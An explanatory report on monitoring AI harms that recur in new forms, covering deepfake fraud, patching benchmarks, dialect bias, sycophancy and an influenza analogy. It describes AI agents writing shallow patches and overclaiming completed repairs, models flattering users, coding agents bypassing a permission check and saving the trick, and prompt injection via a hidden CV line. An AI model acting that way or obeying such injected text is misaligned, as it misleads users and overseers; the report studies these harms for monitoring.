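# Monitoring AI harms that recur in changing forms

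## What does it mean for an AI harm to recur in changing forms?

Some harms caused by artificial intelligence systems stop for good when an engineer repairs one fault, but others return after each repair with a new wording, tool, product or victim. No single incident report describes a harm that recurs in this way. To monitor it, somebody has to decide which events count as the same harm and then track their number over time, even as their form changes. Public-health agencies do comparable work with infectious diseases, and much of the vocabulary for monitoring recurring AI harms comes from them.

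A data leak in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is an example of a harm with a repairable cause. In March 2023, some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connects programs to a database. It also reports that the bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a particular nine-hour window. According to *CVE-2023-28858*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the library left a connection open when a program cancelled a request at a bad moment. The next request on that connection could then receive the reply to the cancelled one, so replies were off by one and went to the wrong people. The library's maintainers released corrected versions, OpenAI patched the bug, and the service came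 back.

Fraud with deepfakes (AI-generated audio or video that imitates a real person) has gone differently. In February 2025, callers using a cloned voice of Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister, reportedly asked business leaders for money to free kidnapped journalists. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown deepfake technology developer* page lists one confirmed victim, who sent nearly €1 million. A finance employee at the engineering firm Arup paid out $25 million after joining a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake (IT-Online, *Deepfake-related fraud racks up $1bn in 2025*, 2026). *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) describes an 86-year-old woman who put more than $900,000 into a fake cryptocurrency platform in a scam that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister.

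Deepfake fraud has moved from phone calls to meetings to advertisements, but in each form people lose money because someone they trust seemed to ask for it or vouch for it. The older forms also persist. A cloned voice was reportedly used to defraud a play-school owner in Indore, India, in January 2026, the same year that the UK's financial regulator was warning about the investment version, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). There is no obvious fix. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that people had copied deepfake tools thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority could act, and that no regulator can recall software from anonymous users.

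### The basic terms

An *incident* is one event, bounded in time, in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of media reports on AI harms, has long used a similar definition. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls that definition "eventy" because something has to happen before it counts as an incident. Failed attempts can count too. For example, the AIID's *Fraudsters* page lists a failed 2024 scam in which scammers used a cloned voice to pose as the chief executive of the advertising group WPP.

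A *harm class* is the set of all events that injure people in the same way, whatever technique, system or wording is involved. Deepfake fraud is a harm class that includes the Crosetto, Arup and Ontario cases. A *variant* is one form of a harm class; the cloned-voice call is a variant of deepfake fraud. (The AIID uses the word more narrowly, requiring the same AI system as well. This report calls that an "AIID variant".) A *fix* is any change somebody makes to stop a harm, such as a software patch, a filter, retraining or a product rule. For example, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that xAI blocked its chatbot Grok from editing images of real people in "revealing clothing".

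*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. For self-driving cars it can be miles driven, which companies testing in California must report to the state every year. Epidemiologists use the word for a person's contact with a cause of illness, as in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's textbook *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*. A *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure over a stated period. For example, six collisions in two million miles in one year would give a rate of three per million miles. Dividing by exposure matters because a raw count mixes several factors. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates how readily people notice and report incidents, how much the system is used, and how often harm follows from a given amount of use. If use and the count both double,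 the system may be no more dangerous.

A harm is *endemic* when it persists at a steady level, neither dying out nor surging. Abraham and colleagues classify deepfake incidents as endemic from March 2022 until their data end in September 2025, though their data are media reports and so strictly show only that the reporting has persisted. The term applies to a class of harm rather than a single variant, since one fraudulent advertisement can vanish within days while the fraud behind it continues at its usual level. A harm can be endemic whether or not it is under control. Abraham and colleagues distinguish endemic harms that safeguards are visibly containing from those that no safeguard has much reduced, and they allow that a contained harm can slip back if its safeguard stops working.

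### What makes a harm change form

At least four processes can make an AI harm recur in a changed form. Only some of them need an adversary, meaning someone who wants the result that a fix blocks and tries to get around the fix.

People can adapt to a fix only if there is one. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an incident in which an attacker in Denmark reportedly got past an AI system's safety filters to obtain guidance for a hammer assault. It is less clear whether fraud changes in response to fixes. Ramsey, in *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme*, describes five new deepfake videos for a bogus trading platform about which the British consumer group Which? had already warned several times. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said its systems had automatically removed a few of the posts. The new videos could be a response to the warnings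 and removals, but Atherton notes that the producers of such material adjust it according to what draws clicks and messages. That alone would yield a steady supply of new faces even if no platform ever removed anything.

A new model or product can change the form of a harm without any adversary. At the end of December 2025, an update to Grok made it easy to sexualise pictures of real women and minors. Booth cites one estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. People were already making such images with other tools, and earlier that autumn explicit fakes of pupils at a New Hampshire middle school had allegedly come from a mobile app. Many of Grok's users surely meant ill, but they did not have to get around any safeguards, because the update itself gave them a new way to do this harm. A harm can also change form without anyone meaning ill. When a company replaces one model with another, a filter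 written for the old model's mistakes may not fit the new one's.

Harms also spread into new settings. Chatbots are known for inventing references, and Atherton's list includes two Springer Nature books with purportedly nonexistent citations, as well as a report on the health workforce, by the consultancy Deloitte for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, with similar alleged errors. If the allegations are right, nobody wanted the false references. The writers used a tool with a known weakness in another line of work, and it made the same kind of error there. Fake nude images of pupils have also spread from school to school, with incidents in Mexico, Malaysia and several US states. Someone intends harm in those cases, but the spread does not depend on anyone getting around a safeguard.

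A harm can also recur when users copy a trick from one another, and each of them can alter it a little. Dutch police reportedly answered dozens of call-outs over AI-generated videos of home intruders, roughly as one would expect if many people were repeating a trick they had seen work. A viral prank disrupted a drive-through restaurant's AI ordering system with an order for 18,000 cups of water. Such pranksters may not be trying to defeat any fix, and may not know that one exists. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, could in principle spread techniques the same way by reading one another's output.

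Only adaptation strictly requires an adversary, and this affects when a monitoring team should look. Adaptation follows a fix, and the people who introduced the fix know its date. Product updates also have release dates. Copying and spread into new settings have no such dates, and they can change a harm's form even when nobody has tried to fix anything. Real cases combine these processes. The investment scams in Atherton's list move between countries (Thailand, Sweden, Greece, Malta), reuse a script that others have evidently tried before, and swap in whichever politician or presenter the local audience knows.

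### Cases that only look like recurrence in new forms

Sometimes a harm recurs because the same fault is still there. Waymo's self-driving cars reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, which prompted an investigation by the US road-safety regulator. The act was the same each time, so a complete correction of that behaviour would apparently end the series. The ChatGPT bug is a subtler case. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Redis package* describes the first repair of redis-py as incomplete because it stopped the leak for commands that a program sends in a batch, but not for commands outside one. The remaining leak received its own number, CVE-2023-28859, so a naive count would treat it as a harm that came back in a slightly different form after a fix, rather than as the unrepaired part of the same fault.

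A single event can also last a long time or hurt many people. One incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements, but the number of victims does not make it 5,000 recurrences. The "Quantum AI" scheme that Which? warned about is harder to classify. The AIID's *Victims of deepfake-enabled fraud* page lists the scheme and related ones as a single incident, dated 1 January 2020, with 28 reports. But individual advertisements for the scheme also have their own incident numbers. One from January 2024 featured the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, and another from March 2026, listed on the AIID's *Deepfake technology* page, featured the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis and his wife. An analyst could therefore count the same history as one six-year event or as a series of separate events, depending on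 which entries they use. If an incident has to be bounded in time, the individual advertisements fit the definition better, and the umbrella entry is closer to a description of the recurrence.

Unrelated events can also share a label. Waymo's cars appear in the same list for running over a cat, for adding to gridlock during a power cut, and for carrying a person trapped in the trunk. These are all "Waymo incidents", but the harms differ, and a fix for one would not help prevent the others. The label "deepfake" is similarly broad, covering both a fake investment tip and a fake nude of a classmate. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorted AIID reports into six mechanisms by which AI causes harm and concluded that no single approach to prevention would cover them all. A rising count under a broad label may therefore be weak evidence that any one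 harm is recurring.

### Indexing the instance and the type

Computer security has faced a similar problem and keeps two lists to deal with it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has an entry for each specific vulnerability in a specific product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, the underlying conditions that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. One weakness in CWE is often the root cause of many vulnerabilities in CVE, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE list.

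The ChatGPT bug is numbered CVE-2023-28858, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) classifies it under CWE-193, "Off-by-one Error". Administrators can use the CVE number to find out which versions of redis-py are safe to install. The CWE number doesn't help with that, but researchers can use it to study how often programmers make this kind of mistake in any product, and whether it is becoming less common. MITRE's reasons for linking the lists include analyzing trends and eliminating whole classes of vulnerability at their source.

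An AI incident corresponds roughly to a CVE record, and a harm class to a CWE entry. However, CWE groups faults by their cause in the code or hardware, whereas a harm class groups events by the injury. Sorting by cause would scatter cases of deepfake fraud across many categories. AI monitoring can still borrow the practice of giving every event two labels, one for the instance and one for the type. MITRE acknowledges that weaknesses can't be sorted neatly by any one characteristic, but one version of its list puts each in a single category to simplify certain analyses. AI harms will need similar compromises, because one event can belong to several classes. For example, using a deepfake doctor to sell a patient a useless cream is fraud and may also damage her health.

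For AI, the upper list exists only in part. The AIID has a second tier, called "issues", but McGregor and colleagues define an issue as a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The tier therefore separates possible harms from actual ones, not types of harm from their instances. Researchers have also built taxonomies of AI risk, including one with 24 subdomains. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) credits these taxonomies with giving the field structure, but warns that research on AI harms tends to lag behind deployment and that new or changing harms call for faster and more flexible monitoring.

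### What happens when a monitor knows only the old forms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team records 40 cloned-voice frauds against companies in the spring, while fake investment advertisements defraud 10 people. Companies then start phoning back before they pay. By autumn, cloned-voice cases have fallen to 5, but the advertisements have 60 victims. If the team tracks only cloned voices, it will correctly report that the fix worked and that cases fell by almost nine-tenths, but it will miss the rise in deepfake fraud as a whole from 50 cases to 65. Anyone tracking sexualised images through a list of known apps would have had the same problem when Grok's update arrived.

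Public incident databases are of limited help because, as *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) observes, they record only events that were visible enough for someone to report. In epidemiology, the CDC uses the term "false negative" for a person who has the disease, "perhaps mild or variant", but does not fit the case definition, the written rule for what counts as a case. When a harm changes form, false negatives are concentrated in the newest variant, so the recorded total can fall fastest just when the harm has taken a new form.

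## Does fixing one instance end the harm?

A harm may return after a fix because the fix blocked one route to a fault without removing it. In that case, a better repair would end the harm. But some harms may have no single fault behind them, and then someone has to keep counting cases for as long as the system is used. Incident reports rarely distinguish these situations, since in both the old form declines and a new one appears. Experiments are more informative because a tester can apply a known fix and then try forms of the harm that the fix's designers had not seen.

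### Repairs to software

Such an experiment is easiest to run in software. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 repair tasks built from real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the program, a crash report and one input that caused the crash. Earlier benchmarks often accepted a patch once that input no longer caused a crash. *PATCHBENCH* also tested patches with newly generated inputs that triggered the same fault, and checked that the patched program still handled ordinary inputs correctly.

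The best agent, Codex running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks. It stopped all the related crashes in 81.7%, and in 59.2% it did so without damaging the program's normal behaviour. So 81 patches passed the original test but failed a later one. Shen and colleagues attribute 41 of these failures to a local check the agent added near the point of the crash, so other inputs could still reach the same bug by a different path. Two other agents had similar shares, 47 of 87 and 39 of 72. People made these counts by reading the patches. The published pass rates imply that only 33 of Codex's 81 failures involved a crash on a related input, so at least eight of the 41 local checks must have failed on ordinary inputs.

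In an example from an older benchmark, an error in the part of a program that prepares data caused a crash in the part that reads it. The agent added a check to one of the reading routines, but the others still received the bad data and could still crash.

To make PatchBench hard, its designers chose vulnerabilities whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent that patches only those functions will usually fail. Shallow repairs may therefore be less common in everyday work. The researchers wrote a root-cause repair by hand for each of the 213 tasks, so even the 67 that no agent solved could be fixed completely. When Shen and colleagues raised Codex's budget from $5 to $15 per task, its success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and it then stayed flat up to $25.

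Real attackers can study a patch before they try again. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) let an attacking agent do the same in five software environments whose flaws and fixes had no public description. The attacker could read each patch, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits, meaning the inputs or programs that take advantage of a flaw. In 117 rounds the defender moved first and changed the source code, and the attacker won 115 of them.

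That result is less decisive than it seems. The defender won only if the patched program built, worked and withstood the attack, so a patch that broke the program counted as a win for the attacker. In a separate test of repair alone, the average repair score was zero in two of the five environments, which suggests that some of the attacker's wins followed repairs that had never worked. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, and they caution against assuming that the attacker got past a patch in every win. The rounds also continued from one another, with the same agents and evolving software, so they amount to far fewer than 117 independent trials. In one of the reviewed rounds, however, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original exploit, the attacker read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

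The researchers in the same study measured more directly how often other exploits still work after a patch. They identified 524 test periods in which the software did not change, the original exploit had failed, and they had a result for at least one other exploit. Another exploit worked in 92 of these periods, or about 18%. In the rest, none of the tested alternatives worked, though untested ones might have. Some periods cover unfinished work rather than a submitted patch, which probably raises the figure, and several periods can come from the same session.

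Repair sometimes succeeds more often than attack. When Heldt and colleagues tested systems on 209 vulnerabilities that were already public, one produced working exploits for 161 and repairs for 175, while another produced 201 exploits and 178 repairs. These counts use the lenient test, which accepts any repair that stops the known exploit. But an agent's claim that a repair is complete is unreliable. Of 12 repairs to the unpublished flaws that agents declared complete, nine received less than full marks.

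### Dialect prejudice

Unlike a software bug, which a person can usually find in the code, prejudice that a language model has absorbed from its training text may not sit in any one place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models with texts in African American English and in standard American English. In the stricter version of the test, each pair of texts had the same meaning. The researchers compared the adjectives that each model predicted for the writers, without mentioning race. They also asked the models about African Americans by name, so that they could compare overt prejudice with covert prejudice.

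The fix was training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for African Americans, when named explicitly, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for writers of African American English was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

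The covert form had been there all along, so strictly speaking the harm did not recur after this fix, but a test that named the group would have recorded a success. The evidence that the fix failed comes from one pair of models and nine prompts per condition, which is too little to rule out a modest improvement. However, covert prejudice also affected decisions in the wider set of models. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English.

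The training method may help explain why the covert form survived. Developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, a second model that stands in for human raters. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and frequently gave the African American texts lower scores. A developer who uses such a reward model to reduce prejudice may be passing some prejudice on to the model being trained.

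GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the pattern has appeared in later ones. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on adjectives that matter in housing decisions. Negative adjectives became more likely when a sentence was in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin. Earlier studies of this kind had not covered Pidgin. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.12 standard deviations respectively, and only modestly larger than the differences in a dummy comparison between people who like red and people who like blue. The Pidgin sentences came from a language model, although two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. The study measured probabilities inside the models, not decisions about tenants, so it is better evidence that the prejudice persists than that it does much damage.

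In that paper, Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and institutions, made negative adjectives less likely than standard American English did. Anyone tracking the whole class by averaging across all three dialects would therefore have found an effect close to zero and missed the penalty on the other two.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried a fix aimed at the covert form. They trained one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard English version. The model rated one tweet at a time during training. When the researchers tested it the same way afterwards, the gap between the ratings of the two versions had narrowed for six of the 12 traits. They then asked it to rate the two tweets side by side, as an employer ranking candidates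 might. According to the paper's list, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved in the one-at-a-time test, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any particular trait.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that labelling the tweets by dialect tended to make the bias worse, which they present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. Both results can be right because the studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked the model about a named racial group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues showed it a tweet and named the dialect. A model can describe African Americans in general favourably and still rate a text lower when it carries the dialect label.

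In all of these studies, the models' judgements differed when only the dialect changed. None of the fixes the researchers tested removed this difference, but some reduced parts of it. Instructing the models to be fair also helped in the side-by-side test, although how much it helped depended heavily on the wording. These results don't prove that the prejudice can't be fixed.

### Sycophancy after a rollback

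Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that suddenly made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

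Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This removed whatever sycophancy the update had added, though it is hard to say how much, since the company's account gives no measurement from before or after. OpenAI's launch checks included tests of answers on subjects such as suicide, but no test for sycophancy. Its general tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

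Rolling a model back to an earlier version still leaves whatever sycophancy that version had. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traces sycophancy through successive stages of training. In most of the model families it covers, sycophancy was already present before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training then increased or reduced it. If that holds for GPT-4o, undoing one round of post-training would not remove the underlying tendency.

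Later measurements fit this account. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5, in its ordinary chat interface, was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and disagreed with users more often, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it compared offered users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend by release date since 2024 (p = 0.136). *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini. The middle generation was worse by a small but statistically clear margin, and the newest generation's score was close to the first's.

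These results look like an endemic tendency with occasional surges, one of which OpenAI ended in April 2025. However, the measurements describe how models behave in tests, not how many people are harmed, and results from a single date can mislead. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October and found the reverse of what another team had found in mid-August. The results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same on both dates.

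Whether a fix appears to work also depends on the form of the test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses only questions that a model has shown it can answer, and counts how often a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. All three models changed their answers more often when the opinion came over several rounds, or through a description, than when the user stated it once. A developer who tested a fix only with the single statement would therefore get the most favorable result. Benchmarks have widened for similar reasons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that early tests checked whether a model repeated the user's preferred answer, while more recent ones also cover sustained pressure over many turns and excessive support for the user's self-image.

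### Prompt injection, and a similar harm that a fix did end

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve them for interview. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never be able to fix this completely.

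The argument rests on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into something like a web form and the database runs it. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the program's command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats that text as a command, however it is worded. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight or try to detect attacks, but the model itself does not enforce the distinction these measures add. Blocking known phrases is the weakest defence because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

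David C bases this argument on how present models work and gives no attack rates in the post. David C also says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way developers mitigated SQL injection. The main premise would no longer hold for a future kind of model that kept instructions and data apart.

SQL injection is the best example of a harm with many variants that did not keep returning. People first described it in the 1990s. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. It was fixable because every variant depended on the database treating data as commands. Developers could state an exact rule to prevent this, and software could enforce it on any input, including inputs nobody had anticipated. Even so, the harm declined only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults, which let developers build safe websites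 with less deliberate effort.

Other successful fixes also dealt with harms that had a single source. The ChatGPT data leak of March 2023 depended on one error in one library. The sycophancy surge of April 2025 depended on one update, which OpenAI could withdraw for everyone. Deepfake fraud has no such single source, because a cloned voice on the phone and a fake advertisement need not share any software.

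Developers can also end a harm without repairing the fault behind it. David C recommends limiting what a system can do, and quotes the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading email from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools. A stranger could still mislead the model but would gain much less by it. This could end thefts of private files through one product, for example, while prompt injection itself continued. It would not help with the CV, where the model's verdict is the harm and no tool is involved.

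### How to test whether a fix covers new forms

The software studies suggest a general test. A team groups the known variants of a harm into families, builds the fix using only some of them, and tests it on the rest. If the fix works much better on the families used to build it, it probably relies on features specific to those variants.

In PatchBench's simple version of this comparison, the agents knew one crashing input but did not see the related ones. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored almost the same on the known input (97.2% and 96.2%), but nearly 12 points apart on the full set (81.7% and 70.0%). Even the full set is a fairly easy test, because most of the new inputs came from a search that began with the original one, which makes them close variants of it rather than separate families. Shen and colleagues also reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the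 Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures four families of sycophancy separately: changing an answer when the user pushes back, siding with the user's stated opinions, giving excessive emotional or social support, and absolving users who have behaved badly. Suppose a team trains a fix on examples of pushback and opinion, then measures the share of sycophantic answers in each family before and after. The numbers here are invented, and the last column shows the reduction as a share of the rate before the fix.

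| Family | Used to build the fix? | Rate before | Rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Yes | 40% | 4% | 90% |
| Opinion | Yes | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Social support | No | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| Moral absolution | No | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The average reduction is 85% in the families the team used and 10% in those it held out. If the team had tested only pushback and opinion, it would have reported that sycophancy was nearly gone.

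The team needs the rates from before the fix to tell whether it worked. If moral absolution had started at 5% and stayed there, its final rate would look as good as the rate for pushback, even though the fix had done nothing. How the team divides its examples matters just as much. If it pooled them all and held out a random fifth, every family would appear in both sets, and the held-out score would be nearly as good as the known one. The held-out examples have to differ from the known ones in whatever the fix might depend on, such as wording, topic or format. In the dialect study by Kondapally and colleagues, much of the improvement disappeared when the test introduced a new format, the side-by-side comparison.

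A team with enough resources should build the fix several times, leaving out a different family each time. It should report the results for each family separately, because an average can hide a family on which the fix has no effect. The number of held-out families also limits what the team can conclude, since ten thousand prompts from two families provide only two observations of how well the fix works on a new family.

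The test also needs cases in which the original behavior was right and should be kept. Some of the failed patches in PatchBench stopped the crash by deleting the feature that contained it. Similarly, a chatbot that never changed its answer would score perfectly on resisting pushback, so the team should include conversations in which the user's correction is right.

If there is time for only a few test items, an earlier version of the same model can help in choosing them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that, for Tülu-3 70B, 90% of the items selected with the model's preceding training stage were among those where the final model gave way most, compared with 50% of the items selected with a sibling model. Items chosen this way are good for finding failures, but they would overstate how often the model fails in general.

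A good score on held-out families is still weak evidence that a fix will hold up against people who can examine it. The attackers in the experiment by Heldt and colleagues read each patch before they responded, whereas a held-out family is set in advance and does not adapt to the fix. Once a team has improved its fix in response to a failure on a held-out family, that family belongs with the known forms, and the next test needs a new one.

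## How far does the comparison with evolving pathogens hold?

Health authorities keep updating the flu vaccine because the virus keeps changing. Influenza is therefore an obvious comparison for AI harms that return in a new form after a fix, and some researchers have begun to use the mathematics of epidemics to describe failures in groups of AI agents. Methods for tracking one may help to track the other if the same process is at work in both, but they could produce wrong results that look reliable if the two share only a vocabulary.

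### How influenza gets past immunity

*Review of Influenza Virus Vaccines* explains that influenza viruses copy their genes with an enzyme that makes errors, called mutations, and cannot correct them. Some mutations alter the two proteins on the virus's surface, haemagglutinin and neuraminidase. People who have had flu or a flu vaccination carry antibodies that bind to particular sites on those proteins and block the virus. If a mutation changes one of those sites, the antibodies bind less well, and viruses with the mutation infect more people than viruses without it. Their descendants inherit the change, so the mutated form becomes more common with each round of infection. Biologists call this process immune escape.

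Selection happens when viruses vary, their descendants inherit the differences, and some forms leave more copies than others. None of this requires intention. Here selection depends on immunity, because the mutation would give no such advantage in a population without antibodies. A fix for an AI harm could play the same part as immunity. The *selection pressure* of a fix is the advantage it gives to the variants it does not stop.

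Antibodies usually still recognise a virus after a few mutations, but over time a lineage can become different enough to infect people who were immune to its ancestors. This gradual process is called antigenic drift. According to *Insights from Avian Influenza*, H3N2 has been drifting since it entered the human population in 1968. Antigenic shift is abrupt and rarer. Different influenza A viruses can swap whole gene segments, and the result may carry surface proteins to which few people are immune. *Roles and Mechanisms of NLRP3 in Influenza Viral Infection* lists 18 types of haemagglutinin and 11 of neuraminidase, which could in theory combine in 198 ways. According to *Epidemiology of influenza over a ten-year period in Belgium*, the new proteins come from birds, from other mammals or from strains that have not circulated in people for decades.

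Birds are a reservoir for influenza, meaning a population in which a pathogen persists even when no person has it, and from which it can reach people again. In the National Academies' *Understanding the Introduction of Pathogens into Humans* (2026), the ecologist Barbara Han describes a project that used the traits of bat species to predict which ones carry filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. Researchers found new Ebola viruses, including one in Sierra Leone in 2018, among the species the project ranked highest.

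The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each infected person causes. It depends on how many contacts an infected person has and how often a contact leads to infection. If R is 2, then 10 cases lead to 20 and then 40. If R is 0.8, they lead to 8 and then about 6, and the outbreak dies out. R determines whether the total number of cases grows, while selection determines which variants cause them. Immune escape connects the two, because a variant that can infect people with antibodies has a higher R among them than related variants do.

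### Choosing a vaccine before the season

The World Health Organization (WHO) has to choose influenza vaccine strains before anyone knows which viruses will dominate the season. Choosing early leaves time to manufacture and distribute the vaccines, which takes at least six months according to SciLifeLab, a Swedish research centre. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) describes two consultations a year, in February for the northern hemisphere and September for the southern. Experts from WHO's network of laboratories analyse surveillance data on the viruses, according to WHO's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2025).

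Lineages change at different speeds. In September 2025, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) still listed an influenza B virus from 2021 for the egg-based vaccine, alongside an H3N2 virus from 2024 and an H1N1 virus from 2025. Five months later, WHO replaced the B and H3N2 viruses and kept the H1N1 virus.

The forecast can also be wrong. In 2025 an H3N2 variant called subclade K emerged after WHO had chosen the vaccine strains, as the flu researcher Danuta Skowronski explains in CIDRAP's *With an absent CDC and mismatched 'subclade K' flu strain*. It had 11 mutations in haemagglutinin compared with a recent vaccine strain, and by February 2026 it made up 91.5% of H3N2 samples in the US, according to *Vaccine-Elicited Antibody Responses to Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K* (2026). Even so, CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* reports that flu shots protected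 people better than expected.

An AI company can change a filter much faster than a manufacturer can make a vaccine, but like the manufacturer, it builds each fix from examples of past harm, which are always older than the variants the fix will be used against.

### What would have to be true for AI

Each of these ideas has a possible counterpart in AI, but each counterpart depends on a condition that somebody would have to check.

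| Idea | Possible AI counterpart | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | A reworded prompt, a new scam script, an agent's unplanned shortcut | New forms keep appearing, and a fix stops some of them better than others |
| Inheritance | A copied prompt, a saved memory, a model trained on earlier outputs | The copy keeps the feature that got the original past the fix |
| Selection | A filter that blocks some forms more than others | People or systems repeat a form more often because it succeeded |
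| Drift | A series of small rewordings | Small changes add up until the fix no longer works |
| Shift | A new model, tool or product | The change is large enough to make the old fix irrelevant |
| Reservoir | Downloaded models, stored prompts, private groups | The harm persists where the fix does not reach, and can spread from there |
| R | The number of agents or users who take up a harmful technique from each one already using it | One case causes the next |

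It is easy to assume that an AI system inherited a behaviour without having shown it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses it again, and a later model trained on that work may pick up the same habit. Only the second agent's behaviour can evolve, because it can be passed on. Gong and colleagues also point out that similar failures in several descendants of a system do not prove that one passed the failure to the others, since they may all have been exposed to the same cause.

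Some of the harms described so far do not meet the condition for selection. Nothing suggests that covert dialect prejudice spread because the overt form had declined. Fraud is a better candidate, since scammers have good reason to repeat a script that makes money. But if they mainly follow clicks, as Atherton's account suggests, the selection comes from the audience rather than from a fix.

The idea of a reservoir, a host population such as bats in which a pathogen persists, applies almost literally. A company can stop its own image generator from undressing people in photos, but tools that others have already downloaded will keep working. In one respect these are worse than an animal reservoir, because a file can persist without a living host.

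### A worked example of selection

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people attempt some harm 10,000 times in each period. At first, 99% of attempts use form A, 1% use form B, and all of them succeed. A company then introduces a fix that stops 95% of A attempts and 40% of B attempts. People copy what worked, so each period's attempts have the same mix of A and B as the previous period's successes.

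In the first period after the fix, 495 of the 9,900 attempts with A succeed, as do 60 of the 100 attempts with B, for a total of 555, down more than 94%. But B now makes up about 11% of the successes, so it makes up about 11% of the attempts in the second period. In that period, 446 attempts with A and 649 with B succeed, about 1,095 in all. In the third period, B accounts for 59% of attempts, and total successes reach about 3,759. An attempt with B is 12 times as likely to succeed as one with A (60% against 5%), so the ratio of B to A grows twelvefold each period. Eventually nearly everyone uses B, and successes level off near 6,000.

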